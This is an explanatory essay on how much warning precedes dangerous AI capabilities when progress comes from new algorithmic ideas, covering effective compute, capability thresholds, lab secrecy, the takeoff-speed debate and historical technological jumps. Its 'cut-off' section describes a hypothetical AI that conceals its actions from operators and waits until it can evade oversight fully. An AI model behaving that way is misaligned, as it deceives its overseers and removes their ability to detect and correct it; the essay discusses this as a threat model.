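# Warning time for dangerous AI capabilities when progress comes from new algorithmic ideas

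## What warning time means and why ideas might shorten it

Warning time is the time between the first sign that would justify preparing for a dangerous AI capability and the moment an AI system has that capability. The capabilities that worry developers and governments most include helping a novice build a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into computer networks, and doing AI research with little human help. Preparing safeguards can mean hiring a security team, training a model to refuse certain requests and checking that the refusals hold, or replacing the encryption on a company's machines. Response time is how long this work takes, from the day it starts until the safeguards are adequate. If warning time is shorter than response time, the capability will exist for a period without adequate safeguards.

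AI systems improve partly because developers use more computing power, which grows along trends that outsiders can follow, and partly because someone finds a better method, which can happen at any time. Progress from ideas may therefore give less warning than progress from scale. Whether it does, and by how many months, matters to anyone who plans to wait for clear evidence before acting. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may turn out to be useless, but waiting could leave society unprepared, for instance if capabilities leap. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI also warned in July 2026 that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*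 (2026).

### Compute, data and methods

A language model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. More compute (the number of calculations used in training) lets developers train a larger model on more material. More or better data gives the model more to learn from. Better methods, such as a different network design or extra training after the main run, get more out of the same compute. Algorithmic progress is improvement from better methods and data rather than more compute.

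Researchers combine progress from more compute and from better algorithms in a single measure, effective compute, which is the training compute that older methods would have needed for the same result. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, defines the increase between an older model and a newer, stronger one as how much more compute a team with the old algorithms would have needed to match the new model, given about three months to adapt to the larger budget. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed only half as much for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold. The factor of two from better algorithms is called the compute-equivalent gain.

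In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. For algorithmic efficiency, they cite a central estimate of threefold growth a year, from a study with an uncertainty range of twofold to sixfold. Multiplying the central figures gives roughly fifteenfold growth in effective compute a year. At that rate, a single new method with a compute-equivalent gain of five, on top of the usual improvements, would bring progress forward by about seven months. Using the low estimate for algorithmic efficiency gives about eight and a half months, and using the high estimate gives a little under six. These figures are rough because they assume that a model's abilities depend only on effective compute.

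A trend line through past models already includes the effect of a normal year's worth of ideas, so new ideas make capabilities arrive early only if they are "over and above the usual flow". This means either an unusually large idea or a run of ideas that comes faster than before.

Increases in scale are also easier to see coming than new methods. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, as Bengio and colleagues note, and companies announce data centres costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in advance. A new method may be a few pages of code, and it need not wait for a larger training run. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which beats GPT-4.5 on a range of tests even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Anyone judging by compute would have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model. Some methods can be applied at low cost after the main training,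 so a model can become more capable after developers have tested and released it.

However, compute growth gives only partial warning, and new ideas can take time to have an effect. Observers can watch data centres to estimate how much compute is coming, and use scaling laws (the measured relationships between compute and a model's average error) to predict roughly how the error will fall. They can't use either to predict the date on which a model will be able to design a pathogen. Bengio pointed out in January 2025 that engineers have to fit a new method to existing hardware and software before it is of much use, and that some methods show their full benefit only in large training runs. Such methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. The need for large runs delays their effect, which helps, but people who run only small experiments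 may overlook their importance.

### Thresholds and commitments

Developers and regulators try to tie preparation to evidence by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. They usually do this through if-then commitments, which require safeguards Y if a model can do X. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a model whose advice would give a malicious novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could do neither would have to hold back the model, and probably pause further development once the warning signs appeared.

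Such a rule is attractive because people who disagree about whether the danger is near can all accept it, but the safeguards have to be ready by the time its condition is met. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has said publicly that several of its teams had to expand their hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting its own standard in time. A workable rule therefore needs a safety buffer, which is a gap between the test result that raises the alarm and the threshold itself. It also needs an evaluation cadence, which is a schedule for how often, or after how much progress, someone runs the tests. Google DeepMind researchers wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that the less predictable the improvements are, the wider the margins must be. Their own plan assumes no large jumps in general capabilities relative to compute, research effort and data, which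 is the point in dispute in the debate about sudden jumps.

### Notice lost to steps and to speed

A jump on a mathematics test and a jump in hacking skill have no natural common scale, but one way to compare them is to count how many months each would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. For example, a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. In the figures that Bengio and colleagues cite from 2025, the best models completed half-hour software tasks about 80% of the time, and that length had been doubling roughly every seven months. A single release that doubled it would have been a jump of about seven months of progress.

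Suppose that a threshold is 12 months away at the current rate of progress and that the safeguards take 9 months to prepare. A developer that starts today finishes with 3 months to spare. If a new method then adds 7 months' worth of progress at once, the developer has only 5 months of notice, 4 fewer than it needs. If the method instead doubles the rate of progress, the developer has 6 months, 3 fewer than it needs.

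The step is an example of a discontinuity, a single advance equal to many months or years of earlier progress. The doubling is a trend break, a lasting change in the rate of progress, which may come with or without a step. A step subtracts a fixed number of months, while a faster rate divides all the remaining time, so the step shortens the warning more when the threshold is close and the faster rate shortens it more when the threshold is far off. If the threshold is 24 months away and the safeguards take 18 months, the same 7-month step leaves 17 months, which is one too few. The doubled rate leaves 12 months, which is six too few.

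The timing of the step also matters. If the 7-month step comes in month 8 of the original example, it carries the model past the threshold that same month. A developer who had been preparing since the start is one month late, but one who had been waiting for something alarming to happen has no notice.

Recent evidence makes a doubled rate plausible. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on a composite index of benchmark scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At 1.9 times the old rate, the threshold in the example arrives after a little over 6 months. Across the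 interval, it arrives after about 4 to 8 months, which is before the safeguards arrive in every case.

Some other analyses of the data leave the developer more time. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. At 1.4 the developer in the example is less than two weeks late, and at 1.1 it has nearly two months to spare. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. This suggests that the acceleration came from methods and data, though it doesn't show which ideas contributed or whether any one of them had a large effect.

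### Notice lost to secrecy

The example so far has treated warning time as the same for everyone. In practice, at least three groups learn of a capability at different times: laboratory staff first, then governments and outside evaluators, then the public. If an idea stays inside a company, the company's own researchers can have as much warning as before while everyone else gets none.

The clearest recent case comes from cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government made its own announcement on 2 December, so everyone else began preparing months after the laboratories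 could have. The secrecy had a purpose, because publishing a weakness before anyone can repair it helps attackers. Both companies also moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years out to the first half of 2027, which shows that response time depends partly on how hard people work at it.

Governments sometimes gain warning time by asking a developer to limit early access to a model. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess what the model could do. OpenAI launched it publicly on 9 July 2026.

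Outside evaluators may see more evidence than the public but be unable to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster, so readers got the conclusion without most of the reasons for it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the released models alone could support the view that there had been a single step, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, while the unreleased models show a lasting acceleration. Someone planning from public data would thus have allowed for losing a fixed number of months of warning, when the loss was actually greater for capabilities further away.

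Insiders can also cause delay without secrecy, by misreading their own evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July 2026, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. In the 12-month example, an outsider who starts four months late has 8 months of notice, one fewer than needed, even if progress stays on trend.

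### Abilities that no existing test measures

An idea can also produce a kind of ability that nobody was tracking. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. Models improved sharply at this once people prompted them to work step by step, which required no change to the models themselves. One might have expected gradual gains as models grew. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment similarly warns that a model that seems to lack a dangerous ability may show it after different prompting, further training or access to more tools.

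Warning time can't be measured in months of earlier progress here, because there is no earlier trend. If there is no sign of the ability before it appears, the warning time is zero, and the developer in the example is short by the full 9 months. Laboratory staff get no more warning than the public unless they happen to try the new method on the right task.

### The International AI Safety Report on breakthroughs

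The International AI Safety Report said in January 2025 that sudden improvements in AI algorithms that are both large and broad "are rare but cannot be ruled out". Bengio explained that conceptual breakthroughs are too few to forecast by extending past trends, and that statistical studies of benchmark records offered only suggestive evidence that large sudden gains are unlikely. He added that even after a breakthrough, practical obstacles could delay its effects for many years.

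The writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before the report was published the following month, OpenAI shared early results from o3, a reasoning model. Such a model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning (reward for good results), to work through a problem in text before answering. Bengio added a note at the front saying that o3 was significantly stronger than any predecessor on several of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one of them, it had reached a level that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. An expert assessment of how fast things can change had therefore gone partly out of date within weeks, though this doesn't refute the word "rare". Introducing a shorter update in October 2025, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, wrote that significant changes can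 come within months, "sometimes weeks".

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that algorithmic advances can "enable qualitatively new capabilities" and that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge, but they give no comparable judgement of how rare breakthroughs are. They present four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, in which a lack of major breakthroughs is one possible cause of a stall and significant breakthroughs help drive the fastest progress. They consider all four scenarios plausible and call planning for several of them essential. They also report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable sudden leaps in capability really are.

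## The arguments for and against sudden jumps

People who argue about sudden jumps mostly agree that AI could eventually transform the world very quickly, but they disagree about how much would happen first. If weaker systems cause years of upheaval before a dangerous one exists, even people who don't follow benchmark scores will have warning. Hardly anyone will if the dangerous system comes from a project that looked unimpressive a few months earlier. Participants call this the question of takeoff speeds, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from useful to far more capable than people. Most of them are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and superintelligence beyond it. Many of the thresholds that developers test for are well below that, but the reasoning about jumps applies to them too.

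### Whether a worse version comes first

The best-known case for gradual progress is *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018). It argues that someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI before AGI itself, because the worse version is easier to build. That version would already be enormously valuable, with economic and military effects almost as great as AGI's. Many people are trying to profit from AI, so they will build and use it as soon as doing so is profitable. Very large effects should therefore come before overwhelming ones. Christiano also argued that if a group can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth someone's while, six months earlier, to raise half as much for an AI that could radically transform the world.

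Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. As Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year. Growth that fast would be obvious, and it would give governments years of notice of the final explosion in growth. It would give much less notice of the first model able to help someone build a pathogen, which could arrive while the growth figures still look ordinary. Christiano has also put the chance that the one-year doubling comes first at about 30%.

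In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements rather than a few big ones, and that rivals copy and trade these improvements, so no project gets far ahead. He also wanted people to test theories about distant events on familiar ones first, and familiar industries mostly advance in small steps. But even if most of the value comes from small improvements, an occasional large one is still possible, and one may be enough to use up a developer's warning time.

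### Whether a near miss has nearly the same effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and debated Hanson in 2008, responded to Christiano's essay passage by passage in a published conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that a worse version nearly always comes first, but denied that it must have nearly the same effect. He argued that a system with nineteen of the twenty necessary insights can deliver far less than 95% of the result.

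Yudkowsky's clearest example is a nuclear reactor. A pile of uranium in which each neutron leads, on average, to 0.999 further neutrons is almost identical to one in which the figure is 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting strength, while the second has grown about 22,000-fold. He expects AI that improves AI to behave like this. Below some level of skill, each improvement leads to less than one further improvement and the process dies out, but just above that level, each leads to more than one and improvements keep multiplying.

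Yudkowsky puts more weight on the example of chimpanzees and humans, which have similar brains, although only humans build power stations. Christiano had anticipated this example. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build power stations, so weaker versions of that ability didn't have to appear first, whereas AI developers are always looking for usefulness and will pick up every partial success. Yudkowsky replied that the example still proves that a small change to a brain that is good at a chimpanzee's tasks can yield one that is good at a vast range of other tasks.

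Both points seem right, and they are compatible. Humans show that a small design change can have a huge effect, but not how likely AI developers are to come across such a change without first passing through useful intermediate stages. Yudkowsky allowed that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a language model's numbers during training, may lead through more of those stages than evolution did. In 2018, Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts reviewed the reasons people had offered for expecting a discontinuity, including the human example. It found none that convincingly raised the odds above the low rate at which technologies in general make such jumps.

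### Whether anyone would see it coming

Christiano's argument also requires that the route to AGI be known and that many people be pursuing it. On his view, nobody should get the chance to spend $1 billion on the decisive method before someone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks the history of technology is full of such chances. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for things that people could find out but mostly haven't. The Wright brothers and the builders of the first atomic pile worked in large fields where plenty of money was going to other approaches, and that money didn't produce a slightly worse aeroplane or bomb first.

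Christiano answered that huge gains from a single trick are common for projects that are catching up but rare for those in the lead, because the leaders have already taken the easy gains. In his view, a jump like that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, happens when a field moves from lone programmers to a large laboratory, and even then amounts to a few years of progress. He expected investment to reach trillions of dollars by the time of AGI. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if cumulative spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year.

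Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the visible warning signs. Yudkowsky expects regulation and institutional inertia to limit AI's economic effects until very late. He pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the time goes to approval, so designing one faster would change little. If he is right, normal economic growth is not evidence that dangerous capabilities are far away, and anyone waiting for Christiano's four-year doubling of economic output may wait too long.

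Yudkowsky raised a different problem in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. People may see warning signs and still not act. He drew on experiments in which smoke drifted into a room where students were waiting. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those in groups tended to look at one another and stay put. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people act on it because they won't look foolish for doing so. He argued that AGI has no such alarm and is unlikely to get one, since key technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive. For example, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew.

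These examples come from people who were too pessimistic, but AI has also had decades of overly optimistic researchers, so the examples are weak evidence of how often jumps occur. The essay is more relevant to how people use warning time. A technology can advance smoothly for years and still surprise people who spent those years waiting for someone else to react.

### What each view rules out

Christiano's main complaint in the 2021 exchange was that Yudkowsky claimed credit for past surprises without saying which outcomes would contradict his view. They tried to find a bet about Codex, OpenAI's early coding model. Christiano expected it to earn less than $10 million a year at first and its income to double annually after that. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. He would have been only mildly surprised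 if, ten years later, AI was a big deal and AGI had not arrived.

Christiano later tried to use revenue to compare the two views. Suppose the sudden view implies that general AI systems will be earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year when takeoff comes, with each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. Once revenue passes $1 billion, two of the six ranges have gone by without a takeoff, and the odds shift towards the gradual view by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, four have gone by and the factor is 3. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, rejected the exercise. He believes that some future kind of AI will take off suddenly, but he can't infer from this how much today's different kind will earn, just as a physicist can't infer the half-life of tritium from the conservation of energy.

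Byrnes's reply works for people who think language models aren't the main route to dangerous AI, but not for those who expect language models themselves to improve suddenly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, treats the investment boom as roughly two-to-one evidence for gradual progress. That would raise an undecided person's confidence in gradual progress from 50% to about 67%, but would hardly change the view of someone who was already sure.

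The two men did make different predictions on one point, the automation of AI research. Christiano expected it to happen gradually, with AI at some stage making the whole field advance twice as fast as people could alone. When Christiano spoke of AI doing all of the research, Yudkowsky said that this sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, and so doesn't happen. METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic and attributed it mostly to AI assistance. This looks much like Christiano's milestone, although he meant the entire field, and METR's figure was lower when it included other laboratories.

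The gradual view is less reassuring than its name suggests. Christiano thought AI might double the speed of research again after another six months, and once more after three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 12 months. Real bottlenecks would lengthen this period, but the time between an obvious acceleration and extreme capabilities could still be about as long as it takes to prepare safeguards.

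### A new paradigm out of obscurity

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) gives the fullest recent argument for a sudden takeoff ("foom" is slang for a runaway increase in intelligence). He starts from the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar repeating units. The instructions for the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with this one brain design, without any modification to it. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that nobody has yet found. He also concludes that language models lack this algorithm and will never reach superintelligence.

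Once the new kind of AI is doing anything that looks like a step towards AGI, he expects superintelligence to take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario many people consider alarmingly fast, has millions of person-years of research over the same stage. In calendar time, he expects the new AI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in zero to two years, and he doesn't rule out that this could happen within a single training run. Training might need no more than one gaming graphics card. Tens of thousands of groups could then do it, and a government would learn little even by monitoring every large data centre.

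He argues that the gap would be short because a brain-like system, unlike a language model, would not learn by imitating human text. Imitation makes language models useful early, while they are still weak. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. It would be useless for a long time, and whatever finally got it to human level would soon take it further.

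In a reply under *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt objected to each step. Developers would first have a weaker version of the new method, which they could make useful earlier than Byrnes expects by combining it with language models or training it partly by imitation. A simple core doesn't imply quick development either, since modern language models took years of work even though a 30-page guide could convey most of what matters about them. Byrnes had challenged gradualists to name the bottleneck that would hold a half-working system back for years. Greenblatt suggested efficiency, because the first version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain to match an expert, and closing that gap would take time.

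Byrnes conceded that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential. His exceptions were Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also argued that rewards don't guarantee discovery, citing the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that had stayed unsolved despite a $1 million prize. But he also expected language models to remain research aids in the same class as search engines and code editors, and METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that they are already more than that.

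This affects the amount of warning as much as the likelihood of a jump. If language models help to find the next paradigm, the discovery will probably come sooner than Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years, and it will more likely happen inside a company that has a testing team. The company's staff might then get some warning, whereas nobody would get any if the discovery came from a lone group with a graphics card. Byrnes's argument would be much weaker if a brain-like method were moderately useful for several years first, or if it needed a data centre before it did anything interesting. He has since argued that the long series of algorithmic gains in language models reflects their reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share.

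### Unused compute

If language models stall, a better method might still arrive soon, even though neuroscientists have looked for the brain's algorithm for decades. The best argument for this comes from a comment under Byrnes's essay, which says that the experiments have only just become affordable. A human lifetime of learning takes very roughly 3×10²³ calculations. That much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. GPT-4's training used nearly 70 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, so existing machines could try out brain-sized learning many times over.

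New algorithmic ideas weaken the usual link between capability and a visible build-up of compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a hundredfold increase normally takes nearly three years. But a developer who discovers a method on a small cluster can run it on one a hundred times larger as soon as the larger cluster's owner agrees. Even a modest idea can produce a jump this way if its results keep improving with scale. Yudkowsky made the same point when he argued that a developer with a working artificial brain, unlike evolution, can make it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips.

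Based on the record of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from self-play, Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase would take between two and three and a half years. A developer with enough spare machines could make it in a single large run.

However, companies already use their large clusters for existing models, so a new method has to beat what the old method achieves on the same cluster before it advances the frontier. The first working version may also be inefficient. If it needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime, as in Greenblatt's example, one run costs about $200 million at the 2025 price. Only a large company or a government would attempt that, and neither would then have a hundred times more compute in reserve. The argument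 from unused compute therefore works only if someone finds a reasonably efficient version first. Language models developed in the opposite order, with expensive versions first and cheaper ones later. Evidence against the argument would be a series of promising new methods that gained nothing extra when developers ran them at a hundred times the scale.

### Steady progress past a cut-off

Danger can also increase suddenly without any new algorithmic idea. Many harmful acts succeed only if the attacker beats an opponent or gets every step right, so a smooth rise in ability can produce an abrupt rise in the success rate.

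Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task in fewer than 1% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9%, in 90%. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see almost no successes for a long time and then a rapid rise. Coding agents followed something like this course in 2025, going from somewhat useful in February to doing much of the work of software development in November without a change of paradigm.

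A cut-off doesn't always mean a quick change, though, because the speed of the change depends on how fast the underlying ability improves. In chess, a player rated *d* Elo points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, so going from an expected score of 10% to 90% against the same opponent takes about 760 points. Chess engines have gained about 50 points a year over four decades, and at that rate the change takes about 15 years. At 400 points a year, it would take less than two. The cut-off argument is therefore strongest when progress is already fast, which is also when developers have the least time to respond.

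Under the cut-off argument, people who watch outcomes lose their warning time. A developer that tracks the error rate per step can see a model approaching the cut-off, if it knows where the cut-off is. Testers can work that out roughly for a task such as finding a software flaw, but nobody knows where it is for persuading officials or evading human oversight. The argument would look weaker if each modest gain in test scores turned out to bring a modest increase in harm.

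Yudkowsky's most worrying case is a model that is aware of the cut-off. An AI that could hide 95% of what it does from its operators would expect to get caught, so it would have a reason to do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything. The earlier system that Christiano's argument requires would exist, but it would give no warning because it was waiting. This behavior would by its nature be hard to observe, but the idea implies a testable prediction that models should behave better when they believe someone is watching.

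### How large the breakthrough would have to be

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 10% chance to less than three months, 25% to less than a year, 50% to less than three years and 80% to less than ten. He called the three-month figure especially shaky. His model contains no sudden leap, so the whole change could take less than a year even if progress is continuous. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

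A forum calculation from 2025 assumed that an AI acting on its own would need a time horizon of at least one working year, or 2,000 hours, to kill 100 million people. The best models then had a horizon of about two hours at a 50% success rate, and it was doubling roughly every six months. At that rate, the required thousandfold increase would take ten doublings, or about five years. Reaching it in six months would require progress ten times as fast.

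The assumption about the working year matters a great deal. One critic replied that a task's total length is a poor guide, because AI can already do some very long tasks, such as writing a billion words of fiction, by splitting them into short pieces. The longest part that can't be split up matters instead, and in a coordinated cyberattack on infrastructure that part may take no more than a month or even a week. The starting point matters too, because horizons have lengthened since 2025. The table shows how long it would take to reach each level if horizons doubled every six months.

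| Horizon the attack requires | Starting from 2 hours | Starting from 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 26 months | 14 months |
| One working month (about 167 hours) | 38 months | 26 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 60 months | 48 months |

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has an estimated compute-equivalent gain of about 10 to 50. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, that equals 10 to 17 months of progress. Covering the original five years would take between three and a half and six such inventions, but a single one could extend the time horizon from eight hours to a working week. The transformer's benefit came slowly, with GPT-2 released two years after the 2017 paper. A developer with today's tools and spare compute would probably move faster.

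Larger leaps have occurred in narrow fields. DeepMind's AlphaFold may have advanced protein structure prediction by five years or more. A leap of that size in programming could speed up AI research, and other capabilities would follow. The 2025 calculation put the chance of such a leap in any six months at less than 3%, partly because companies had spent heavily on coding for years without achieving one. That estimate predates the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic.

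Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the pure form of Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two weeks. He gives about a 10% chance to a jump that happens before AI can fully automate AI research and is worth at least two years of overall progress, or roughly a 400-fold gain in effective compute. In the earlier example of a threshold 12 months away, such a jump would take the model past the threshold the same day. These are one person's judgements, and he describes the 3% as unstable.

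He has also distinguished a breakthrough that unfolds within a month from one that unfolds within a year. He put about 10% on a single month's breakthrough producing very powerful AI from well below that level, and about 40% on very powerful AI emerging during a period when a method less than a year old was making progress much faster than usual. He considers reasoning models arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of their period, and even they looked continuous to him. His estimates make a sharp speed-up over several months about four times as likely as a leap within one month. A developer that tested often enough could detect the speed-up while it was happening.

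## How often past technologies jumped ahead of their trends

AI Impacts found no convincing reason to expect a jump in AI more than in other technologies, so how often other technologies jump is relevant to AI. Its researchers collected cases between about 2015 and 2019. They measured 38 trends (one passage of their results says 37), including the speed of Atlantic crossings, the height of buildings and the power of explosives. Ten events each delivered more than a century's worth of progress at once.

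### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers chose what to measure. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google for images of abrupt graphs, which gave them about ninety candidates. They then looked for measures with usable data. For the cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, they used the weight of cotton cleaned per worker per day. They left about fifty candidates unexamined or unfinished.

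Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, provide a simple example of the calculation. The record for that temperature rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 in 1986, or 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 the ceramic YBCO raised it to 93 kelvin. At the old rate, the extra 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years instead of one, so the jump put the record 140 years ahead of its trend.

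The researchers assumed exponential rather than linear growth where it fit the past data better. When measuring jumps, they always subtracted the time that had actually passed, so a field that stagnated for a century and then suddenly caught up would not count as having jumped. They accepted a faster trend as the new baseline only after two jumps in a row, so one burst of progress can count twice.

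A jump was "moderate" if it equalled 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, "large" if it equalled more, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. The robustness test excludes some very large jumps. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the long-run trend in record heights, but that trend had been almost flat since the pyramids, so small gains counted as many years of progress. The Washington Monument beat the old record by only about nine metres and was more than a century ahead.

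### The ten large jumps and their causes

The ten events that passed both tests are below. The causes given for them come mainly from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), where they are often guesses.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Means and will to build big |
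| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | New method competing with ships |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Renewed funding after the first cable failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Unusual military aim |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft reached the necessary range |
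| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | About 130 | New design theory and a valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New physics and huge spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets reached the necessary range |
| YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of material |

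Five more events were robust jumps of 10 to 100 years: the warship *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower (against a more recent trend), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, some pellets that reached space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of some trend, but the trend was too short or noisy for the jump to mean much.

Only nuclear weapons, YBCO and perhaps the bridge are in the table because of a new scientific idea. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace can tell, it was built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. It lost money for years. The Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles up because the German army wanted to frighten Paris from 75 miles away and was willing to sacrifice accuracy and payload. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but nobody had wanted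 one.

Whether a technology jumped ahead of its trend also depends on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words. The cable's 2,085-year jump therefore applies only to short messages.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) also sorts the trends by what they measured. Large jumps, robust or not, occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six that tracked something close to a product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker. Six trends is a small sample, but the pattern fits Christiano's argument that progress is smoother where many people are trying to make it. That argument gives less reason to expect smooth progress in dangerous capabilities such as help with pathogens, which no AI company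 is trying to sell. Skill at hacking is closer to what the companies sell, because it overlaps with programming.

Jumps also tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with such changes, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. After YBCO, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, 14 times the old rate. She calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a developer that has just seen a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, which would reduce warning time further.

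### Why a third is not the base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers picked trends in which somebody already suspected a jump, so the 32% should not be read as the chance of a jump in AI. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Even in this sample, 18 trends had no jump of ten years or more, including computer chess, the energy of particle accelerators, and US syphilis deaths after penicillin arrived. In image recognition, the famous AlexNet program was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

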